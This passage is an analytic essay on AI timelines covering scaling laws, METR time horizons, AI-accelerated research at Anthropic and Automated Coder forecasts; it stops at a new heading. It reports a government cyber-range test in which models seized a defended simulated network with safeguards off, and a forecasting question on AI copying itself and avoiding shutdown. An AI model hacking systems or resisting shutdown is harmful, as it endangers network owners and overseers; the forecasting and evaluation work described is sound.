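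A language model's error in predicting text falls predictably as developers add computing power. Each tenfold increase removes a roughly constant share of the error that better training could still eliminate. If that share is 10%, a thousandfold increase leaves 73% of that error. Companies can therefore be fairly confident that a bigger model will predict text better, but each such improvement costs about ten times as much as the one before.

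Reinforcement learning works on whole answers. A developer gives the model a problem and has it write, say, eight attempts. If two are correct, the software adjusts the weights to make the steps in those two more likely and the steps in the other six less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. But if all eight attempts fail, there is no correct attempt to reinforce, so the problems must be ones the model can already solve sometimes.

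Giving a model more computation when it answers usually means letting it write out more of its working, or make several attempts and pick one. When a model runs as an agent, the scaffolding carries out each command the model writes, adds the result to the text, and prompts the model for the next step.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so whatever an agent finds out during a task exists only in the text it is working from or in notes it saves. Many complaints about existing methods start from this limitation.

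### Scale, recombination or a new idea

Someone who thinks existing methods are enough may mean that companies only have to train bigger models on more data. Or they may mean, as Ume did, that researchers will build AI that surpasses humans in every domain by recombining known techniques. Others think that neither approach will work without a new idea.

Hardly anyone argues that scale alone is enough. Pascal, one of the concerned, came close by writing that extrapolating trends in computing power "leads to very dramatic conclusions". Xander added that language models had become useful for writing and coding as their error on text fell. Eve, a skeptic, answered that language models are just "models of language", as Rosenberg and colleagues record. The formula for the error supports Eve to some extent, because it measures how well a model predicts text, and nobody has a formula for working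 out from this which jobs the model can do.

Benjamin Todd currently believes in recombination. In his 2026 post *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he wrote that a mere continuation of existing trends would probably lead to something like AGI in three to four years. Those trends already include a steady supply of modest discoveries, so his forecast doesn't depend on size alone.

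By contrast, Sublime (2025) examines three families of modern AI in *The AI Race* and argues that deep neural networks have too many limitations to be good candidates for AGI.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, is harder to classify. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), he credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, which are programs that follow explicit rules, such as code interpreters and checkers. He thinks this vindicates systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Todd would call much the same thing agent scaffolding. They agree that scale alone did not produce the progress, and their dispute is partly about terminology. But Marcus saw no evidence that Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, was an important step towards broad superintelligence.

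People who think AI needs a new idea often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body for AI researchers. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, 76% of the 475 researchers surveyed thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 67% of the respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies.

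The wording matters because a person who believes in recombination could easily have chosen "very unlikely", as Ume probably would have. The question also didn't ask when AGI would arrive by other means. AAAI published the answers in March 2025, when models that reason at length were still new. Academics may have had less contact with the strongest systems than people at the leading companies, though they also had less financial stake in them. The survey is good evidence that experts rejected scale alone, but it gives little indication of how many thought a fundamental breakthrough was necessary.

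### The alleged missing pieces

The same AAAI project's panel of 24 experienced researchers thought AI systems planned poorly over long periods, could not learn continuously, lacked a structured memory of events, and were weak at causal reasoning and at dealing with the real world, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

A released model's weights stay fixed, so it doesn't keep getting better at a job for years as a new employee does. Agents in 2026 partly make up for this by saving notes and searching them later, though notes are a poor way of storing a skill. Developers can also put new lessons into the next model, which may come soon. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5. But the next model usually won't contain what an agent learned about one firm's customers.

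METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares an AI with a two-hour time horizon to a new hire or freelancer working for two hours, not to someone who already knows the code. An AI that matches a new hire is very useful, but AI that could do everything humans can would also have to match an employee with ten years at the company.

Training also takes far more data than any person needs. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 19,000 years to read a trillion words, and developers train models on more text than that. Once trained, though, a model can often do an unfamiliar task from a description and an example or two. About 85% of METR's tasks are private, so developers probably didn't train their models on them, yet AI completes many of them. Needing so much data is a bigger problem where little exists, as with a rare disease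 or a ten-year project that happens only once. If domains like these are among the last that AI masters, the need for data could delay all-domain AI long after it has stopped mattering for most office work.

Understanding causes means knowing what would happen if you changed something, not just what tends to go together. Gus doubted that scaling would provide this. That argument is weaker for agents, because they can experiment. To repair a program, an agent changes one line, runs the program again and checks whether the fault is gone. METR describes a typical long task as debugging in which each fix reveals new problems, and it is hard to see how an AI could do this without some grasp of causes. But a program responds in seconds, and the agent can always start again. An agent working out why a company's sales fell, or why a patient got worse, usually can't rerun events and has to rely more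 on what it learned in training.

Some skeptics also thought that AI might run out of useful data before it could match people in every domain. In follow-up interviews, two of them told Rosenberg and colleagues that they would change their views on AI progress if AI could train on sensory data much as humans do. Both expected only limited gains from reading text.

Developers have partly met this condition, since leading models in 2026 learn from images and sound as well as text. But a child also learns by pushing things over and seeing what happens, while most training data records other people's experience. The AAAI panel thought that AI still lacked a deep understanding of physical reality despite impressive progress with speech and images. In May 2026, Marcus doubted that the best models could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. Whether today's models would satisfy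 the two skeptics depends on what they meant by "similar", and nobody has published a follow-up interview with them.

Marcus's main complaint is about reliability. METR's best-known figures are for tasks that an AI completes half the time, and few employers would keep a person who failed at half of their assignments. To calculate a time horizon, METR gives an agent six attempts at each of its tasks and fits a curve of the form

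P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, P(t) is the AI's chance of success, H is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. By Todd's figures, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14 hours at 50% reliability but only one hour at 80%, so k is about 0.5. At 99% reliability, the same curve gives a horizon of only eight seconds of human work, which is mostly a reason not to extend the curve that far. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%.

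Agents also fail some tasks consistently, not just through careless slips. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent can fix a slip by checking its work and trying again, but this doesn't help with tasks it fails every time.

Reliability has improved since, and by September 2026 the best models' 80% horizon was about three times as long as Opus 4.6's. But people still have to check the work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that apparently finished work by OpenAI's agents could contain mistakes that took substantial human effort to correct.

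None of these weaknesses has stopped AI from improving quickly so far. Learning on the job seems the most likely to require new methods, because existing ones separate training from use. It is also the ability whose absence would matter most in the last few domains where humans still lead, because experience there is hard to write down.

### What the trends show

Trends can help settle whether progress is stalling. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025 and found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the trend again.

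| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about three and a half minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had one of five hours and 20 minutes. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would require about five more doublings, which would take just over a year at the fastest of these rates and nearly three years at the slowest.

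The tests soon became too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set of tasks as nearly saturated. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and none would take over 30. METR had timed people on just five of those 31. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. AI had become too capable for METR's tests to measure accurately, which makes forecasting harder but is hardly a sign that progress has hit a limit.

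Lengthening AI's time horizon may also be harder at some points than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent speed-up after 2023 may come from models passing through this easier range. But the time horizon has since grown far past 30 minutes, where gains are harder, without slowing down.

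Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that AI ability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which always stands for the same increase in temperature. Time horizons can therefore grow exponentially without ability itself doing so, which means we cannot read a date for all-domain AI straight off a chart. The objection matters less for predicting when AI will be able to do a particular kind of task.

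Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared four measures of AI capabilities, which were METR's time horizons, Epoch's own index of many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, and a coding benchmark called WeirdML. Epoch's researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. They then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a fairer test than fitting a curve to all the data, because a flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly.

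Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for older models and one for models that reason before answering. The reasoning models made a single jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the older ones. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, though Epoch had only a year of earlier data for it. OpenAI has since measured its own progress on a version of Epoch's index. The technology site ixbt.com reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's figure for the field since late 2024 was 14.

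The speed-up is better evidence for recombination than for scale alone. Researchers had known about reinforcement learning for decades, and progress sped up when they applied it to large language models and had the models produce longer reasoning before answering. But some of the gain may be temporary. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a company's training computation and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold, its share will reach 39% after four years. Soon afterwards, it can grow only as fast as the total. To keep up the pace, researchers would then need to find something else that takes little computation to expand.

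Todd mentions that progress on long tasks could speed up further, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks might be able to do the same over several months. A commenter on his post was not convinced, since a junior programmer who can handle a project of a few weeks is not necessarily ready to lead one lasting years.

### Mathematics and answers that can be checked

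The most striking results of 2026 came from mathematics. In July 2025, the best score on the top tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems, was about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Then AI began to solve problems that no person had solved. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months.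 The previous record for a whole year was four.

The training data didn't contain these proofs, which is strong evidence that AI can do more than repeat patterns from it. AI also did more than search for counterexamples. By djbinder's count, they made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI's latest models rely on a new idea or only on a clever use of old ones, because the leading companies keep many of their methods secret, but if a new idea was necessary, researchers found it quickly.

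The main reply is that mathematics suits existing methods unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can train on as many problems as they can produce. Epoch similarly warned that the three measures that accelerated in its own study were mostly about programming and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises how METR has tried to test other kinds of work. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests they reviewed useful. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November.

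Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other ways in which METR's original tasks were easier than real work. A computer could score them all, and none required the AI to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few had tight limits on resources, and few had severe consequences for mistakes, such as those that follow when a lawyer misses a filing deadline or a surgeon cuts in the wrong place.

OpenAI's data on its own researchers give a rough idea of how much this matters. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This is far below the 80% that the best models achieved on METR's three-hour tasks in September. Part of the gap may come from how the two organisations measure time. METR mostly times people who are new to the task, and an OpenAI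 researcher who knows the code might do in three hours what would take a newcomer all day.

The agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for the systems that run finished models. Much depends on how much an agent has to know about the context of a task, not just on whether the task involves code.

Success on this messier work is also rising. In March, OpenAI's agents had completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents over those months, so the true improvement could be larger or smaller. Naam draws a gloomier conclusion from OpenAI's data, because the length of task that agents could do with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. Both can be true, because agents now succeed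 more often at work they used to fail but are still far from reliable.

Developers can train AI on work that a computer can't check by having experts or another model grade it. Expert grading is slow and expensive. Model grading is cheap, but it trains the AI to produce whatever the grading model scores highly, including confident nonsense if the grader can't detect it. Probably the most important open question about existing methods is how well skills carry over from checkable tasks to the rest. Results so far suggest that they carry over partly and with a delay. A delay of a year or two would make little difference to a forecast of all-domain AI, but if progress levels off on the work that is hardest to judge, powerful AI could arrive soon while all-domain AI remains far away.

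### Whether the inputs can keep growing

Even if existing methods could produce all-domain AI with enough resources, companies might not be able to get those resources. Todd's argument about chip factories suggests a slowdown around 2030. AI chips have also become scarcer, as their rental prices show. The price of computation had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but Todd found that it rose by about 30% in four months in early 2026.

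Memory is scarce too. AI chips need fast memory close by to hold a model's weights and the text it is working on. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the world's available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). AI's share can therefore only about double. After that, AI companies' memory supply can grow only as fast as manufacturers build new factories or fit more memory onto each chip.

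Adding electricity supply takes longer than adding chips, because power stations and grid connections can take years to build. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws up to 700 watts, so a million of them need about 700 megawatts before cooling, which is most of the output of a large nuclear reactor. If a company's computing power grows fourfold a year and its chips do 30% more work per unit of electricity each year, its demand for electricity roughly triples every year and is about 90 times as high after four years. The company might sustain this growth for one or two more years, but not for ten.

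Companies don't yet have the money for all of this. Shares in AI companies fell sharply in November 2026, and the Nasdaq Composite dropped by 5.5% on 5 November. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the midterm election results would slow data centre construction.

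Chips that are already running keep running when share prices fall, and companies have often ordered the next ones well in advance. Revenue is also growing quickly. By Todd's estimate, the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. If investors stay nervous, that will probably affect the size of the models that companies train around 2028, rather than next year's.

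Slower growth in computing power would hurt scale alone the most, since it relies on nothing else. Recombination would suffer less, although researchers need computing power to find out which combinations work. Companies can also get more out of each chip as algorithms improve. So limits on inputs are a good reason to doubt that the pace of 2024 to 2026 will continue through the 2030s, but a weaker reason to expect a wait of centuries, because computing power would still be growing.

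### Danger may come first

An AI could be dangerous without surpassing people in every domain. It could have a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause very large harm, while still forgetting what it learned yesterday or being unable to judge a philosophical argument. Vincent's example was an AI that is very good at hacking but worse than people at many other things.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, measures whether models can break into simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In December 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had taken over its most difficult network without human help in every run they completed. The network had strong defences, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never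 succeeded. Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network only that April.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than the testers had intended. Nobody was defending the network during the attack, whereas a real company might notice the intrusion and respond. Even so, breaking into a well-protected network takes skill, and models built with existing methods, or something close to them, did it.

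Similar evidence mattered to both groups in the 2023 study. Rosenberg and colleagues expected one question to bring the groups closer together than any other that would resolve by 2030: whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the real world. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 1%. If it happened, the median skeptic would have raised the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 from 0.1% to 1%. The institute's test covers only one skill that such an AI would need, and it took place in a simulation. Even a positive answer to the full question would not have alarmed James, a skeptic, very much, because the AI might barely pass, might not want to harm anyone, and might be unable to improve itself.

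## Whether AI will speed up its own development

AI companies already use AI for some of their research, and better AI can take over more of it. This feedback loop could speed up, as the concerned expected, or it could slow down, because improvements usually get harder to find.

### When the loop gains speed

A company's software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work it gets from a given set of chips. Suppose AI does all the company's research and the number of chips stays the same. Each time software efficiency doubles, the company gets twice as much research done per month, but the next doubling will take more research than the last.

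Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The next doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and the AI does that research twice as fast:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and every doubling takes equally long. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before, and if it is below 1, each is slower. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If the first takes a year, this is how long all ten take:

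| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes twice as long | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | Takes 19% longer | 25 years |
| 1 | Takes equally long | 10 years |
| 1.2 | Takes 11% less time | 6 years |
| 2 | Takes 29% less time | 3 years |

Nobody has measured r at a company where AI does all the research, because no such company exists. The value of r may also change. It can't stay above 1 forever, since there must be some limit to what a chip can do, but that limit may be far beyond human ability. While people still do part of the research, better AI speeds up only the part that AI does, so the loop is weaker than in the table.

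The formula also leaves out experiments. To test an idea, researchers often have to train a model with it, which requires chips that software can't supply. If experiments take up 40% of a project's time and AI does everything else instantly, the project goes only 2.5 times as fast. This was one of Erdil's reasons for doubting that better software alone would greatly speed up AI development.

Better software loosens this limit. More efficient training reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and researchers who choose experiments well need fewer of them. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and testing ideas in large models takes more computing power as the models grow.

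### Three milestones

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, uses three milestones to track the feedback loop of AI speeding up its own development. With an *Automated Coder*, the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. With a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, a company would rather rely on that AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which the group takes to include all white-collar work.

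The first two definitions depend on which of two things a company would rather give up, so people may still be useful after AI reaches either milestone. A haulage firm would rather lose its accountants than its lorries, but it still employs accountants. Top-expert-dominating AI is a stricter standard than powerful AI, but it falls short of all-domain AI if physical work counts, because its definition doesn't require any.

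The gap between the first two milestones, AI that can do all the coding and AI that can do all AI research, might be short. A commenter on the blog Interconnects, who thinks a rapid software-driven acceleration is likely, guessed that people would need perhaps five years to get from the first to the second without AI's help. If AI made that work five times as fast, it would take one year.

### A date for the Automated Coder

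*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives a simple way to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. It starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the method extrapolates uplift minus one, the extra speed that AI adds.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, put the current uplift at 2 and thought that uplift minus one was doubling every five months. He expected an uplift of about 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19:

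number of doublings = log2(19 / 1) = 4.25

At five months each, these doublings take 21 months, which gives May 2028. Changing one number at a time shows which ones matter most.

| Change to Kokotajlo's numbers | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.6 months | November 2027 |
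| Uplift minus one doubles every 8 months | June 2029 |
| The Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Nobody knows exactly what uplift the milestone requires, but the exact figure has little effect on the forecast. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months. Even an uplift of 1.04, which few people would notice, delays the date by only two years. The forecast depends much more on the assumption that uplift will keep growing exponentially, and if it levels off at 5, for example, the Automated Coder never arrives.

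The three forecasters also considered time horizons, revenue and their own judgement. Their median forecasts for the arrival of the Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, and Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

### How much AI speeds up people's work

Kokotajlo's uplift of 2 is a compromise between an experiment that found very little uplift and a survey that found a lot.

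In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR repeated the study from August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero.

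METR considers the new result unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

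Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take five hours by hand. AI makes no difference to eight of them and cuts the other two to half an hour each. The true uplift is 50 hours divided by 41, or 1.22. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the experiment, the measured uplift is 1.

Surveys don't have this problem, but they rely on people knowing how long their work would have taken without AI. In METR's first study, developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about value as well as speed. A researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week gains a lot of speed, but little value if the dashboard hardly matters. The median worker reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

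METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew that people had badly misjudged such gains before. METR also looked into seven people's reports of gains of tenfold or more. It could inspect the work of only two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so participants may have been unusually keen on AI.

On one question, the median worker estimated the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold for March 2027. Uplift minus one therefore doubled about every seven months in the first year, but the workers expected it to grow by only half in the second. Their forecast is far more cautious than Kokotajlo's, though it concerns value rather than coding speed.

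Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. According to Lifland and colleagues, the staff's estimates of coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in the seven months to April 2026. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date.

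The staff may well exaggerate, but the trend could still be right. If AI's true extra help were always a fifth of what they report, it would also have grown twelvefold, from 0.05 to 0.6. The trend is wrong only if the degree of exaggeration has changed, for example because a new model has made the staff more excited.

Anthropic has also used small surveys to argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and thought the survey provided little evidence either way. It had too few respondents and answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from those models was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

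Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, was sceptical of the reported fourfold gain. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, it asked Anthropic to have an outside group question staff and managers, and to publish what Anthropic's leaders think the speed-up is. METR did part of this a few months later.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Another way to measure AI's contribution is to check whether a company's models are improving faster than before. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no payment.

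METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The earlier period used for comparison, March 2024 to October 2025, already includes the arrival of reasoning models, so the estimated doubling is in addition to the speed-up that Epoch AI had linked to those models.

Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many test results into one score. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), Anthropic's best score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR calculated that the rate increased 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of estimating the tests' difficulty gave increases from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold.

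The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. The usual index may have understated Anthropic's recent progress because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are. Or Anthropic's original figures for its older models may have been too low, which would mean that part of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

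Anthropic finished training three more models, all unreleased, between July and October. Their scores are hard to reconcile with the argument that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed. As Mowshowitz points out, you could make that argument from public models alone.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. More hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR did not think they could account for how long it had lasted.

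People still direct the research. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps them with their work and can't yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. They also described early signs that this might change soon.

Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with an older model. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and it may be far too high. But even if it were correct, overall progress could easily be only twice as fast. Suppose that without AI, 45% of the time needed for research goes on things AI can't speed up, such as waiting for experiments. If AI makes everything else 12 times as fast,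 the whole process goes twice as fast:

1 / (0.45 + 0.55 / 12) = 2.0

In this example, even infinitely productive staff could raise the pace only to 2.2. Anthropic might therefore already have most of the speed-up it can get, unless it finds a way to use less computation for experiments. METR looked for such obstacles and saw no evidence of a serious one in the next 12 months. But it was not confident, because its view had changed several times as it received more data.

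Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the details about obstacles and much of the basis for the 80% guess. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster.

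That is a believable reason, but it means outsiders have to trust METR. METR did criticise Anthropic publicly, saying that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. It also disclosed that one of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

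The evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic is fairly good, because the test scores, interviews and surveys all support it. The evidence that the acceleration is twofold, or that AI caused most of it, is weaker. Before METR's report, Todd thought AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

### From twice as fast to 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's numbers give the same figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.24 if overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, and 2.6 if it is three times as fast.

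Making overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast would take much more than a 1.7-fold increase in how much researchers get done, because part of that progress comes from using more computing power, which AI assistance hardly affects. If computing power accounted for half of progress, the other half would have to go 2.4 times as fast.

The result surprised the forecasters. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their full model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. After trying several methods, they all now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, as Anthropic has since begun to do.

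| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing experiments keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The automation of Anthropic's research tasks continues on trend | Late 2027 |
| Each point on the capabilities index keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
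| Tom Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| The full model, using only simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods overlap a lot. Several rely on what Anthropic reports about its own staff and research. Davidson's model gives this date only if we assume that r is above 1, meaning that better software alone can keep the loop accelerating.

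The last method also treats the 1.7 as certain. When a measurement comes out at a value to which a model gave a very low probability, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. If AI's true contribution is nearer 1.24, Lifland and colleagues kept the wrong simulated futures, and the February date is too early. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

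Others read the same evidence a little differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if each gain in speed helps produce the next. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028, later than most of the dates in the table.

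A delay of a year or two would matter little to the disagreement between the skeptics and the concerned. Whether the acceleration continues after AI has taken over the research matters more, and a year of data from a company where people still direct the work can't settle that.

### Choosing and judging research

If computing power for experiments is the main limit, AI has to become good at choosing which experiments to run, a skill researchers call research taste. A company that gets the same findings from half the computation can run twice as many projects on the same chips.

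AI's taste may already be fairly good. In Lifland and colleagues' full model, the typical simulated future that matches the 1.7 figure has AI's taste equalling a median researcher's in September 2026. But this level is derived from METR's estimate rather than from a test of AI's taste, so if the estimate is too high, the level probably is too.

METR's own staff, however, found none of the AI-designed tests they reviewed useful. Designing a good test requires judging in advance what is worth finding out.

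Choosing the next experiment may be easier for AI than judging a research proposal before anyone has tried it. The model gets a result after each experiment, so it can recover from a bad guess. A company can also train models on the outcomes of thousands of short experiments, whereas the value of a research direction may take years to become clear.

A Superhuman AI Researcher might not need to be good at judging proposals if it can test nearly all of them with little compute. That could work for small changes to a training method, but not if each test meant training one of the largest models. A company that had automated everything else might then still depend on a few people to decide what was worth trying.

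### From AI research to every other domain

A Superhuman AI Researcher would not automatically be better than people at anything else. AI research suits AI unusually well because it happens on computers, most experiments produce results within days or weeks, and the people who build the models understand the work, since it is their own. METR also did not know how well its estimate of a doubled pace applied to broader, less well-specified tasks.

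Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, but they give top-expert-dominating AI only a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They therefore see a real possibility that AI will take longer to master the rest of office work, even if AI does the research.

An AI that does research could also work on AI's weaknesses, such as its need for so much data. People learn a profession from far fewer examples, so better learning methods must be possible, and such an AI might find them quickly. These methods would help most in domains where the necessary information exists but is scarce.

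AI would help less where nobody has the necessary information yet. If it takes five years to find out whether a drug prevents dementia, AI could design a better trial and analyse the results in a day, but the trial would still take most of the five years.

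## Whether the planning fallacy applies to AI

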